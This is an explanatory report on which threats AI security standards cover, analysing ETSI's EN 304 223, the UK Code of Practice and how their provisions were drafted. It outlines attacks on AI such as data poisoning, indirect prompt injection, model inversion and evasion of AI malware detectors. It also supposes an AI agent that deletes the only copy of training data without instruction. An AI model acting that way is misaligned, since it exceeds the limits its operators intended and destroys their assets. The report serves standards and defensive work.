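# Which threats security standards for AI systems should cover: conventional threats, attacks on machine learning, and attacks by other AI systems

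## What a security standard is, and the kinds of threat an AI system faces

A security standard for AI systems is a document in which a standards body sets out how the people who build and run such systems should protect them. No list of measures protects against everything, so the writers of a standard have to choose which threats it covers. A model that answers customers' questions runs on ordinary servers, which a thief can break into like any others. The model also learned its behaviour from data, so somebody who tampers with the data can change what it does without touching its code. The intruder may be an AI system that works for a criminal group. The model may also do damage that nobody asked it to do, without any intruder. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) set up a group in 2019 to deal with threats to AI systems from conventional sources and from other AIs,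 and standards bodies and governments have since made different choices about which threats to cover.

### Kinds of document and their force

A standard is voluntary unless something outside it makes it binding. 3GPP, the partnership behind the standards for mobile networks, reproduces the definition in EU Regulation 1025/2012, which describes a standard as a technical specification that a recognised body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Within a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Each numbered requirement or recommendation is called a provision.

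ETSI's *Standards, Specifications and Reports* describes the several kinds of document ETSI publishes. The committee that drafts a technical report or a technical specification also approves it. A technical report contains explanatory material. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025) is a technical report on how machine-learning systems can fail at each stage from data collection to upgrade, and its list of permitted verbs omits "shall". A technical specification contains requirements, and ETSI uses this form when it needs to publish a document quickly. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025) is a technical specification that sets out what an AI threat is and how it differs from other threats.

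A European Standard needs the approval of Europe's national standards organisations, which must then add it to their own national standards. ETSI adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) on 8 December 2025. The national organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. The standard remains voluntary for companies in those countries.

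A harmonised standard is a European Standard that the European Commission requests to provide technical detail in support of a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law the standard covers. A company can usually comply another way, but it then has to show for itself that it meets the law's requirements.

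Governments also issue guidance worded like a standard. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) uses "shall" throughout, but the government defines the word as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so an organisation that hasn't adopted the Code has no duty under it. The government matched the wording used by standards bodies because it intended the Code to help create an ETSI standard.

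A law binds everyone it applies to, whereas a code can be voluntary. Under provision 9.1 of the UK Code, developers shall make sure that the models they release have been tested as part of a security assessment, but they can choose not to follow the Code. Article 9.6 of the EU's AI Act, which ETSI cites in its problem statement, requires tests of high-risk AI systems, and companies it covers cannot opt out. Laws can also refer to standards for their detail. ETSI's *The Standards Ecosystem* (2023), a set of teaching slides, gives the example of the EU directive on accessible public-sector websites, which refers to the European Standard EN 301 549.

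### What counts as a threat

In ETSI's threat ontology, a threat consists of an asset, a threat agent, and an adverse action by that agent on that asset. The asset is whatever somebody wants to protect, such as a model or its training data. The threat agent is whoever or whatever carries out the adverse action, and can be a person or a program.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to find tumours in scans. The scans used to train the model are an asset. A dishonest employee is a threat agent, and the harmful action is relabelling some of the tumours as healthy tissue. If an outsider with a stolen password relabels them instead, the asset and the action are the same, but the threat is different. The hospital then needs another defence, because background checks on staff don't stop outsiders. A standard that leaves out a kind of agent may therefore leave out the measures that only that agent makes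 necessary. One disputed point is whether AI attackers make any such measures necessary.

The harm is usually a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, three terms that ETSI defines in the problem statement. Confidentiality is the assurance that only authorised people can access information, and an outsider who reconstructs patients' scans from the model's answers breaches it. Integrity is the assurance that information and the methods of processing it are accurate and complete. The relabelled scans are no longer accurate, so they have lost integrity. Availability means that authorised users can reach and use the system when they need it.

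ETSI describes the whole task of securing AI as maintaining these three properties throughout a system's life. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a project by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI, uses the same three properties, though it refers to protecting "information and users". The three properties fit some harms better than others. If an AI system deletes another company's files, that company loses availability, but the AI system's own data and functions may be unaffected. A standard that aims only to keep the AI system itself intact would not cover the incident.

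### Who attacks, and by what method

Discussions of AI security often confuse the question of who attacks with the question of how the attack works. The attacker may be a person or an AI attacker (an AI system that carries out an attack at the direction of a person or group), or there may be no attacker. A conventional threat is one that any computer system faces, such as a stolen password, unpatched software or a dishonest employee. A machine-learning attack works only because the target learned its behaviour from data or follows instructions in text. Examples are data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in training data, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system will read.

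The answers to the two questions can combine in any way:

| Who attacks | Conventional method | Machine-learning method |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A thief uses an engineer's stolen password to copy the model | A malware author alters a program until a machine-learning security product classes it as harmless |
| An AI attacker | An AI system, on a criminal group's orders, finds an unpatched server and breaks into the model that runs on it | An AI system generates disguised ransomware that an AI-based detector fails to recognise |
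| No attacker | An AI agent with the task of freeing disk space deletes the only copy of the training data | A careless team collects inconsistent data, and the model that learns from it makes errors |

The machine-learning examples are all based on ETSI's documents, while the conventional ones are illustrations. ETSI uses the malware author as an example of evasion, and refers to research in which generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks that train against each other) evade ransomware detection. The careless team comes from the problem statement, where ETSI notes that data can become "poisoned" accidentally as well as maliciously.

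The row without an attacker contains two different kinds of threat. Bad data collection is an ordinary human mistake. The agent that deletes the training data has taken an uninstructed action, a harmful action that neither its operator nor an attacker directed it to take. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with software tools, and it needs permissions to do so. The agent in the example doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a bug, because its operator gave it the right to delete files. A security team that watches only for intruders would therefore not detect this threat.

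A real attack can fall into more than one cell. An attacker who wants to poison training data has to reach the data first, perhaps with a stolen password, so a single operation can use both methods. ETSI notes more generally that an attacker may have to pose as an authorised user before corrupting data. It also classes data poisoning as "information corruption", a category in its older classification of threats to computer systems generally. The distinction between the methods can still be useful, but anyone who wants to exclude one of them from a standard has to say where mixed operations belong.

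The line between a person using an AI tool and an AI attacker is similarly blurred. ETSI reports that fraudsters used voice-mimicking software to persuade an energy company employee to make a bank transfer, at a cost of $240,000. If the fraudsters chose the victim, planned the call and used the software only for the voice, the attackers were people. If a system had picked the victim and held the conversation on their orders, it would count as an AI attacker. Many degrees of delegation lie between these two cases, and an investigator who sees only the victim's records may be unable to tell which one occurred.

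### "Adversarial AI" and the three roles of AI

The phrase "adversarial AI" obscures this difference between attacker and method because it has two natural readings. The first is attacks on machine-learning models. The UK government uses the phrase this way in the Code's glossary, for techniques that exploit weaknesses in the way AI systems work. It adds that these are "not a distinct type of AI system", presumably because it expected some readers to think they were. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also uses "adversarial AI attacks" to mean mathematical attacks on models. It contrasts them with ordinary cyber attacks on the AI part of a system, which it describes as often more practical for someone who already has access. The related term "adversarial machine learning" also refers to attacks on models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev,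 Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies these attacks for NIST and offers its vocabulary as a common language for other standards.

In the second reading, the AI is the adversary. It may find a weak server, write a deceptive email or generate disguised malware, and its target need not contain any machine learning. The two readings are easy to confuse. Provision 2.2 of the UK Code, for instance, requires AI systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks". Under the Code's glossary, this concerns techniques that exploit an AI system's weaknesses, whoever uses them, but to a casual reader it looks like protection against hostile AI systems. ETSI's European Standard avoids part of the difficulty because it defines "adversarial attack" as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, and has no entry for "adversarial AI". From here on, "machine-learning attack" refers to the method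 and "AI attacker" to the kind of agent.

AI can be a target, an attacker or a defender in security. ETSI covers AI as an attack target and as a threat agent in its threat ontology, and describes AI in "attack mode" and "defence mode". One system can have more than one role. A machine-learning malware detector defends a company's computers, which gives malware authors a reason to target it. If an AI system generates the malware, AI has all three roles in the same incident. In the energy company's case, only the attacker used AI, and the target was an employee. Standards for the security of AI systems by definition deal with AI as a target, so the argument over their scope is about how far they should also deal with AI as an attacker, or as a source of harm when there is no attack.

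Some recent American documents call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI". An executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to use these terms in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" for the same technologies, though they need not alter older documents (the full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). NIST renamed its control overlays in October 2026 for this reason, so "SI" in them means ordinary AI. ETSI, by contrast, defines "Artificial Super Intelligence" as a level of intelligence significantly beyond that of humans.

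### Four views of what the scope should be

Views on what a security standard for AI should cover vary by document more than by institution. NIST, for example, has produced both a classification of machine-learning attacks and a project to adapt its general controls. One view is that AI systems are software, and organisations should protect them by extending the security controls they already use. A second is that standards for AI should concentrate on attacks that exploit machine learning. A third is that the scope should name AI attackers as well as human ones. A fourth is that a standard should also cover harm that an AI system causes when nobody has instructed it to.

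## How a standard states its scope

A standards committee has a remit, which lists the subjects it may take up. Each standard it writes has a scope clause, which sets out the systems and organisations the standard is for, and provisions, which set out the threats a company has to deal with. The remit, scope clause and provisions don't always match. ETSI's work on AI security has had attacks by "other AIs" in its remit since 2019, but no provision in its main standard, EN 304 223, mentions an AI attacker.

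### The committee's remit

On 2 October 2019 ETSI (2019) announced an Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence. Its founding members included the telecoms companies BT and Telefónica, the equipment maker Huawei, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The group was to write specifications to counter threats that arise from the deployment of AI, including threats to AI systems "from both conventional sources and other AIs". ETSI didn't define "conventional sources", but next to "other AIs" the phrase most naturally means the people, groups and ordinary programs that already threatened computer systems. On that reading, the wording distinguishes threats by attacker without specifying the method of attack.

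ETSI set up the group because of concerns that went beyond attacks. It expected that autonomous machines might make decisions that harm the people who rely on them, "either by design or as a result of malicious intent". It thought the usual security cycle (identify, protect, detect, respond) would need re-examining when such a machine was involved. A shopping assistant built to steer customers towards more expensive goods would harm them by design. The agent that deletes training data to free disk space is harder to classify, since nobody designed or wanted that harm. One could stretch "by design" to cover design flaws, but ETSI left the point open.

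The group first met on 23 October 2019. That December, in a statement to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, ETSI (2019) listed three aims:

- securing AI from attack, where AI is a component that needs defending
- mitigating against AI, where AI is the "problem" or strengthens more conventional attacks
- using AI to improve defences against other attacks

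Poisoned training data falls under securing AI from attack. A fraudulent email that a language model writes to an accountant falls under mitigating against AI, even if the accountant's company owns no AI system. If an AI attacker breaks into a server to copy a model, both aims apply. A standard on securing AI from attack could therefore cover AI attackers without covering all fraud, malware and disinformation.

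At its first meeting, the group agreed on three pieces of work. The threat ontology was to cover AI in all three of its roles, including attacker. The other two, a report on the supply of training data and guidance on security testing, concerned AI as the target of attacks. The testing guidance was to deal with systems whose security can degrade as they keep learning, and whose correct output the tester may not know in advance. The group therefore included AI attackers in its definitions from the start, but its practical work was about AI as a target.

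ETSI has since described the aim of mitigating against AI in several ways, with different scopes. In January 2020, ETSI (2020) called it "mitigating against malicious AI". In a flyer for the present committee, ETSI (2026) wrote "Mitigate the misuse of AI by malicious actors". Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, whereas the 2019 wording, with AI as the "problem", leaves room for an AI system that causes harm without anyone's instruction. The committee's web page, ETSI's *TC SAI*, keeps the 2019 wording. ETSI may have written loosely for a general audience, but the flyer and the web page still differ on whether uninstructed action is within the remit.

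In late 2023 the group became a technical committee, which allowed it to contribute directly to standardisation requests from the European Commission. An Industry Specification Group cannot take on work covered by these requests (ETSI, 2023). At the new committee's first meeting, on 4 December 2023, members elected the consultant Scott Cadzow as chair and took over the old group's work programme (ETSI, 2023).

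The new terms of reference, in ETSI's *TECHNICAL COMMITTEE (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*, keep both "other AIs" and "conventional sources". They add the "societal security and safety aspects" of using AI as a fourth area alongside the three aims. ETSI's example is protecting people whom AI-generated content may target. Cadzow (2024), in *Current and Future Activities of ETSI TC SAI (Securing Artificial Intelligence)*, explained that the committee reads "securing" in its name to mean safe, societal and suitable as well as secure. The terms of reference also limit the committee's focus to machine learning in the short to medium term.

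### The scope clause of EN 304 223

ETSI first published the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. It then consulted through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), and adopted the result as a European Standard in December 2025. The scope clause has four sentences, none of which mentions a threat or an attacker. It limits the standard only by kind of system, subject and kind of organisation.

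The ETSI standard sets out "baseline security requirements for AI models and systems" in its opening sentence. A baseline is a minimum for everything in scope, whatever its risk, so a shop's chatbot and a hospital's diagnostic model start from the same provisions. Because the standard includes models as well as systems, it also covers a company that publishes a model for others to use but never runs a service with it.

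ETSI states that the scope "includes" systems with deep neural networks, such as generative AI, which doesn't exclude other systems. Deep neural networks, such as language models, are models with many layers of simple calculating units. ETSI defines an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs such as forecasts, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. That definition also covers a simple statistical credit scorer. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which gives examples of how to meet the provisions, supports the reading that simpler models are in scope. It recommends that the developer of a fraud detector choose a simpler model, such as gradient boosting, over deep learning when people need to understand the decisions. It would be odd if following advice on how to comply with the standard took a company out of its scope.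 However, ETSI's press announcement (2026) described the scope as covering systems "incorporating deep neural networks" and mentioned no others. A company could cite the announcement to argue that its older models are out of scope, but a press release can't change a standard.

In the third sentence, ETSI treats "AI security" as a subset of cybersecurity and uses the term for the cybersecurity issues within the provisions. A biased decision or a wrong medical answer is therefore outside the standard unless it is also a cybersecurity problem. The standard may cover some uninstructed actions but not others. An agent that emails a customer file to the wrong people has breached confidentiality, which is plausibly a cybersecurity matter even without an attack, whereas an agent that gives a patient bad advice has caused another kind of harm.

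ETSI is more explicit in the guide about excluding the misuse of AI models, for instance to produce misinformation or conduct cyber attacks, though it adds that some of the measures, such as rate limits and access controls, could reduce misuse anyway. The exclusion covers criminals getting a bank's chatbot to write malware for them, but the guide still applies if they direct another AI system to attack the chatbot, because the chatbot is then a target like any other.

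According to the last sentence, ETSI did not design the standard for academics who create and test AI systems only for research, meaning systems "which are not going to be deployed". Being an academic and not deploying a system usually go together, but a company's laboratory may also build prototypes that it never releases, and its staff aren't academics. The exclusion presumably rests on the idea that a system nobody deploys can do little damage. That is reasonable for an image classifier on a laboratory computer, but less so for an agent with internet access, which can act on other people's computers during an experiment. A system that its developer intends to release is in scope from the start, because the standard begins with the design phase.

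### The threats in the provisions

The standard has 13 principles in five phases. Four belong to secure design: raising staff awareness, designing for security, evaluating threats, and keeping people responsible for the system. Secure development has five, which concern assets, infrastructure, the supply chain, documentation and testing. Secure deployment has only one, on communication with users. Secure maintenance has two, on updates and on monitoring, and secure end of life has one, on the disposal of data and models. Under these headings, the provisions nearest to each kind of threat are:

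| Threat | Nearest provision | What it asks for | Does it name the threat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 5.2.1-4 | Everyone involved shall protect sensitive data | Yes |
| Data poisoning | 5.2.4-2 | Developers shall document where public training data came from | Yes |
| Model inversion and membership inference | 5.1.3-1 | Threat modelling should address them | Yes |
| Indirect prompt injection | 5.1.2-2 | Systems shall withstand "adversarial AI attacks" | No |
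| AI attacker | 5.2.2-2 | Developers shall apply controls against attacks through an interface they offer | No |
| Uninstructed action | 5.1.2-6 | The system's permissions shall not exceed what it needs | No |

Provision 5.1.2-2, the broadest, requires developers and system operators to make sure that their systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". The nearest term that the standard defines is "adversarial attack", which uses inputs crafted to cause errors or unintended outcomes. This definition covers both a student who types one trick prompt and an AI attacker that generates ten thousand of them. It doesn't cover a person or an AI that copies a model with a stolen password, because neither gives the model a crafted input. This part of the provision therefore covers AI attackers only when they use crafted inputs.

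Some attacks on machine learning also fall outside the definition. ETSI defines data poisoning as a type of adversarial attack, but it defines model inversion as a "privacy attack", in which an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from the model's outputs. Model inversion can succeed even when every output is correct, so a system could satisfy a strict reading of the clause on adversarial attacks and still leak patients' records.

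Provision 5.1.3-1 partly fills this gap. Its first sentence requires developers and system operators to analyse threats and manage security risks to their systems, using the word "shall". The next sentence only recommends, with the word "should", that threat modelling address attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data). A company that adopts the standard must therefore analyse threats, but it doesn't have to consider these three attacks, and the words "such as" leave the list open to others. The requirement also concerns risks to the company's own systems, so a danger the system poses to others isn't obviously part of the analysis.

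ETSI gives data poisoning more attention than any other attack it names. People tend to discover poisoned data after training, if at all, so ETSI requires a record of where public data came from. It recommends that developers record at least the source, such as the web address, and the time of collection. If somebody later reports a poisoned site, the developer can check whether the model was trained on it. ETSI also recommends that system operators search their logs for unexpected behaviour, and lists poisoning as one possible cause.

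ETSI lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software, both in the standard's introduction and in the press announcement, but no provision mentions it. However, an instruction hidden in a web page is a specially crafted input that leads a model to an unintended outcome, so it meets the standard's definition of an adversarial attack, which systems "shall" withstand under provision 5.1.2-2. ETSI's guide is consistent with this reading. It suggests input validation against prompt injection for that provision, and elsewhere it rates indirect prompt injection as a high risk for a recruitment chatbot and a low risk for a chatbot that summarises internal documents, presumably because outsiders write the job applications. The omission is therefore mostly a drafting problem, but it matters because the guide contains no requirements. An assessor who wanted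 to fail a system for this weakness would have to argue from the definition of an adversarial attack.

Even the introduction doesn't mention AI attackers. ETSI uses the word "attacker" in provision 5.2.2-2, on attacks through an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets outside software use a model. It doesn't define the word, and its example of a control is a limit on how fast anyone can query the model, which slows attempts to reverse engineer or poison it. In 5.2.5-4, ETSI does name system operators and end-users as parties that might try to reverse engineer a model, and it defines these as organisations, employees and consumers. The phrase "autonomous systems" appears once in the standard, in the table of stakeholders, as an example of "affected entities".

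Provision 5.1.2-6 on permissions comes closest to covering uninstructed action. In the guide, ETSI connects it with agentic systems, whose actions "are not fully predictable, and can be coerced by an attacker". Unpredictable actions can occur without an attacker. ETSI suggests that the maker of a chatbot list every system the chatbot can reach, with its permissions, and ask a security specialist what harm the chatbot could do with them. This would partly help with the agent that frees disk space. The agent needs permission to delete files, so the provision wouldn't forbid that permission, but a decent risk assessment would limit it to files that have a backup.

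ETSI doesn't define the words "AI system failure", which appear in 5.1.2-2. To "withstand" a failure most naturally means to keep working, or to recover, when the AI component breaks down, and the guide's advice on incident response and recovery fits that meaning. An agent that runs without breaking down but deletes the wrong files doesn't fit it. A company could choose to count this as a failure, but the wording doesn't require it to.

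### How far the standard falls short of the remit

The committee's remit has four areas, and EN 304 223 deals almost entirely with one of them, securing AI from attack. It has no provision on using AI for defence. Its coverage of mitigating against AI is little more than a recommendation to make users aware of prohibited uses, and its provisions on human oversight touch on the societal area.

On securing AI from attack, the remit names two sources of threats, conventional sources and other AIs, and the standard treats them differently. The provisions deal with conventional sources mainly through ordinary measures such as access control, secure software supply chains and patches. In the guide, ETSI confirms that threat modelling should cover traditional cyber threats as well as AI-specific ones. It suggests that the provider of a language model use both ATT&CK, a catalogue of ordinary intruders'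 techniques by the American research organisation MITRE, and ATLAS, MITRE's counterpart for attacks on AI. ETSI suggests no similar pairing for attacks by other AIs, which the standard covers only where a provision applies to any attacker. A company could adopt the standard and write a threat model in which every attacker is a person without breaking any provision that expressly concerns AI attackers. An assessor could object only by arguing that a competent threat analysis would include them.

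ETSI's announcements of the standard don't explain this, so any explanation is an inference, though one based partly on facts from ETSI. The simplest is that the committee has many documents and nobody meant one standard to fulfil its whole remit. *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) lists separate work on harm from generative AI, including malicious code, deepfakes and disinformation. ETSI has also announced a technical report, TR 104 159, that will apply the standard's principles to generative AI. ETSI's *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), which updates the 2019 group's work, covers AI as an attacker. This division of work explains why EN 304 223 omits deepfakes better than it explains why the standard omits AI attackers that target AI systems, since a company can't learn from an ontology what to do about them.

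The origin of the text also helps explain its scope. In 2024 Cadzow planned to base an ETSI standard on the NCSC's guidelines for secure AI development, and in 2025 he described TS 104 223 as based on the UK's public consultation on a code of practice. The committee therefore started from a text others had written for a narrower purpose. ETSI's guide repeats the UK government's definition of "adversarial AI", which concerns methods of attack. If the committee adopted the British provisions along with their vocabulary, it would also have adopted their omission of AI attackers, which would explain the odd wording of 5.1.2-2 as well. The committee's declared focus on machine learning would also help explain the omission, because a group looking for weaknesses in models has less reason to classify the attackers.

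ETSI's drafting rules may have discouraged it from adding a requirement to withstand attacks by AI systems. Under these rules, a requirement should be precise and unambiguous, and there should be a clear way to show that a product complies with it. Cadzow used these criteria to explain why the committee was unlikely to write requirements on ethics. A requirement on attacks by AI systems would also meet them poorly, because testers would have to choose an AI attacker and decide how long to let it try, and a product that passed one year might fail the next. But testability can't be the whole explanation, because ETSI adopted "withstand adversarial AI attacks", which has much the same defect.

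The committee does not seem to have dismissed AI attackers as fiction either. In 2025 Cadzow called it "essential" to address AI as an adversarial attacker, although on the same slide he complained of "scare stories" in the manner of HAL 9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of two films. He titled another slide "Nothing is really new in AI".

The committee may instead have thought that general provisions already cover attacks by AI systems, since a limit on queries slows down a program as well as a person. The title of a talk that Cadzow, the chair, is scheduled to give on 20 October 2026 offers slight support for this: "EN 304 223 — setting the baseline for addressing agentic AI" (ETSI, 2026). The standard's provisions never use the words "agent" or "agentic", so he evidently believes that they cover agents without naming them, and he may believe the same about AI attackers.

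## How the concerns of users, manufacturers, operators and governments become requirements

ETSI says its work on AI security affects end users, manufacturers, operators and governments. These groups have different interests. For example, a manufacturer wants to keep its model secret, while a hospital that buys the model wants to know how it performed in tests. ETSI's committee took most of the wording of EN 304 223 from a British code of practice, so the groups that responded to the UK government's 2024 consultation on that code had the best chance to influence the requirements.

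### What each group wants and how it can ask for it

End users want an AI system to keep their data private, and to know about weaknesses that could harm them. They raise these concerns mainly through public consultations, though few respond as individuals. Organisations sometimes respond with their members in mind. ACCA's *Consultation*, for example, is the response of a professional body that trains people in accountancy and finance.

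In AI, the manufacturers are the developers of models and systems. They want to protect their models from theft, and they have reason to prefer requirements that are cheap to meet and the same in every market. They can join ETSI, which says it has over 900 member organisations from more than 60 countries, and work on its drafts. They can also act through trade associations. *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*, from the British technology association techUK, asked members to contribute to a joint reply and encouraged them to send their own as well.

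In EN 304 223, a system operator is any organisation that deploys or maintains an AI system, which includes a hospital or a local council. When ETSI set up its AI security group in 2019, "operators" would have suggested telecoms companies such as BT and Telefónica, which were founding members. A system operator needs information from the developer, since it usually can't inspect the model itself. BT can send engineers to ETSI's meetings, but a small council probably can't, and depends on bodies such as the Local Government Association, whose *Call for views on the cyber security of AI* sets out its interest in the consultation.

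Governments want to protect their economies and public services, and they have the most ways to turn their concerns into requirements. They can run consultations, join ETSI and write its standards into law. According to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems*, several Australian government bodies are ETSI members, and Australian rules that took effect on 4 March 2026 require smart-device makers to meet standards based on ETSI's EN 303 645. National standards organisations collect comments in their own countries and vote on European Standards.

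### From guidelines to a European Standard

In November 2023, the UK's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidelines for secure AI system development. The UK government says 19 international partners endorsed them. It based a draft code with 12 principles on the guidelines, and from 15 May to 9 August 2024 it asked for views on a plan to publish the code as a voluntary document and then turn it into a global standard.

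The UK government's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the plan, 80% agreed with it and 11% didn't. Support for including each principle ranged from 83% to 90%.

Respondents were more divided on whether the draft gave developers, system operators and "data controllers" enough detail to improve security, with 45% saying it did and 32% saying it didn't. The government didn't want to make the Code prescriptive, so it provided more detail as advice, in an implementation guide that it commissioned from the IT company Kainos with small and medium-sized companies particularly in mind. The guide became the basis of ETSI's TR 104 128, which gives examples for four situations: a chatbot built on another company's language model, a fraud detector, a commercial provider of a large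 language model, and a small organisation with an open-access one.

Respondents also led the government to strengthen some provisions and weaken others. Developers must now publish cryptographic hashes (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed) for the model components they share, and system operators must give users guidance. The draft only recommended these steps. The government now recommends, rather than requires, the ability to restore a system to a known good state. It also cut back detailed provisions on testing after some respondents called them too prescriptive and pointed out that there is no agreed international framework for red teaming, in which testers act as attackers.

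The UK government added the ambiguous requirement that systems withstand "adversarial AI attacks" to reflect wording that "a few stakeholders" had suggested in the consultation. The requirement is now provision 5.1.2-2 of the European Standard. The government also added a thirteenth principle, on what to do with data and models at the end of their life.

At least one change that the UK government announced didn't happen. The government reported that feedback had led it to change "should" to "shall" in provision 3.4, on continuous monitoring of infrastructure. The Code it published the same day still has "should", and so does the European Standard. This may be a mistake, but nobody corrected it in the later rounds of approval.

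The government published the Code on 31 January 2025, and ETSI completed TS 104 223 on 15 April. National standards organisations then considered the text from 8 September to 8 December 2025. In Slovenia, the public enquiry on the ETSI draft closed on 30 November. TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security* reports that national bodies reviewed the standard as well as approving it, but they don't seem to have changed much. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* reports 72 items under the 13 principles of the April specification, and the European Standard also has 72 provisions.

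Most of ETSI's changes to the British text adapted it for a wider audience. ETSI replaced "UK consumers" with "consumers" and added notes on how developers and system operators relate to the "providers" and "deployers" in the EU's AI Act. In its definition of end-users, ETSI still explains that the group exists because "the voluntary Code" places expectations on others, although the standard doesn't mention the Code anywhere else. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* reports that the UK will update its Code to match the standard.

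### Who receives duties

ETSI defines five roles in the standard, and names the roles primarily responsible for every principle except the tenth, on communication with users. The five roles only partly match the four groups:

| Role in EN 304 223 | Nearest group | Principles that name it as primarily responsible | Example of a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Manufacturers | 12 | Test models before release |
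| System operator | Operators | 11 | Log system and user actions |
| Data custodian | None | 3 | Ensure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data |
| End-user | End users | 0 | Protect sensitive data against unauthorised access |
| Affected entity | None | 0 | None |

The code assigns nearly all the work to developers and system operators. A data custodian controls data permissions and data integrity. The draft code called this role "data controller", but respondents objected because the term already has a meaning in data protection law. Data custodians have less to do than the table suggests, because the principle on supply chains lists them as primarily responsible but none of its provisions assigns them a task.

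End-users' only duty is to help protect sensitive data "such as training or test data". This is reasonable for an employee who uploads customer files to a company's AI system but makes little sense for a consumer who asks a chatbot for a recipe, and ETSI's definition of end-users includes both.

Governments have no separate role. A ministry that runs an AI system is a system operator, with the same duties as a bank that runs one. The position of resellers is less clear. The UK government states in the Code that companies that only sell models, without developing or deploying them, are unlikely to be in scope. ETSI left this explanation out of the standard, which it announced as useful to everyone "from vendors to integrators and operators".

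The definition of "affected entities" seems to exclude some of the people the category was meant to cover. The UK government added the category because respondents pointed out that the draft overlooked people and technology that an AI system affects without their using it. ETSI defines affected entities as individuals and technologies "that are not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. Suppose a bank employee, who is an end-user, uses a model to decide on loans. A customer whose application the model rejects isn't an end-user, because she doesn't use the system. But she is directly affected, so on a literal reading she isn't an affected entity either, while a stranger with no connection to the bank is. The drafters probably meant people who are affected indirectly, but this would still leave out the customer.

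A better definition would make little practical difference, because affected entities appear in only one provision. Under 5.3.1-3, when a cyber security incident occurs, the developer and the system operator "should" help end-users and affected entities to limit the damage, and should agree on the process in contracts with end-users. An affected entity, such as an outside organisation that an AI system damages during a test, has no such contract, and a company that ignored it entirely would still meet every "shall" in the standard.

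### Three concerns and the provisions they became

A user of an AI system may want to know about threats that the developer can't fix. Provision 5.1.3-2 requires that system operators learn of these threats, so that they can include them in their own threat analysis, and that they then tell their end-users. The UK government expanded an earlier version because respondents had concerns about its wording. The provision sets no deadline, and it only recommends that the warning describe the risk, its potential impact and what to do about it, so a system operator could comply with a single vague sentence. There is a reason for some vagueness, though, since a precise warning to a million users will also reach attackers.

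System operators need to know what the developer found in its tests. Under 5.2.5-3 developers "should" share their findings, whereas under 5.2.5-2 system operators "shall" do their own tests before they deploy a system. A hospital that follows the standard therefore has to test a diagnostic model but has no right to the developer's results. The developer does have to support the hospital's tests, and the hospital should hear about any finding that reveals an unresolved threat, because 5.1.3-2 covers it. But it may not learn about faults the developer found and repaired, and knowing about them would help it decide where to look. The UK government made a similar choice about design documents. It recommended rather than required that developers pass them on, because of the "potential complexities" that some developers might face.

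A manufacturer's wish to stop others from copying its model became a requirement. Somebody who sends a model enough questions can train an imitation on the answers, an attack that ETSI calls model extraction in its guide. The controls that 5.2.2-2 requires on a developer's interface, such as a limit on queries, make this harder. ETSI's example starts with reverse engineering, but the requirement also protects users, because the same interface can let an attacker poison the model or extract personal data. A developer would presumably protect its own property anyway, but it has less reason to spend money on preventing harm to other people.

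All three provisions have the same wording in the British Code and the European Standard. In these cases, ETSI's committee and the national organisations approved the balance the UK government had already struck between users, operators and manufacturers.

### How to check that a system conforms

A company that claims to follow EN 304 223 needs a way to show that it does. ETSI planned a separate technical specification, TS 104 216, which it describes as guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the standard's provisions. The specification was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK. ETSI lists it among the documents that may be useful but "are not required for conformance". ETSI suggests using the guide, TR 104 128, to plan tests, but the guide's scope excludes how to verify conformity with each provision.

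The standard also doesn't specify who should do the checking. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment*, guidance from another European standards body, allows assessment by a first, second or third party. In the hospital's case these would be the model's developer, the hospital as its customer, or an independent auditor. The standard comes closest to requiring outside checks when it recommends using independent security testers. But they would look for weaknesses in the system, which can be secure on the day of the test even if its developer has neglected the required records.

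Some provisions are easier to check than others. An assessor can test a query limit by exceeding it. To check provision 5.1.3-2, she could compare the developer's list of unresolved threats with the warnings users received, but she would have trouble finding a threat the developer had left off the list.

AI systems also change after an assessment, so another ETSI specification, TS 104 008, covers assessing them continuously. As Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) explains, a company first turns its obligations into measurable thresholds. Software then collects evidence such as logs and test results and compares it with the thresholds, on a schedule or after events such as model updates. The company can review the results itself or share them with external auditors. The obligations can come from any standard, so a company could in principle apply this method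 to EN 304 223. Software could check the limit on queries more easily than it could assess whether a warning to users was clear.

### Who takes part

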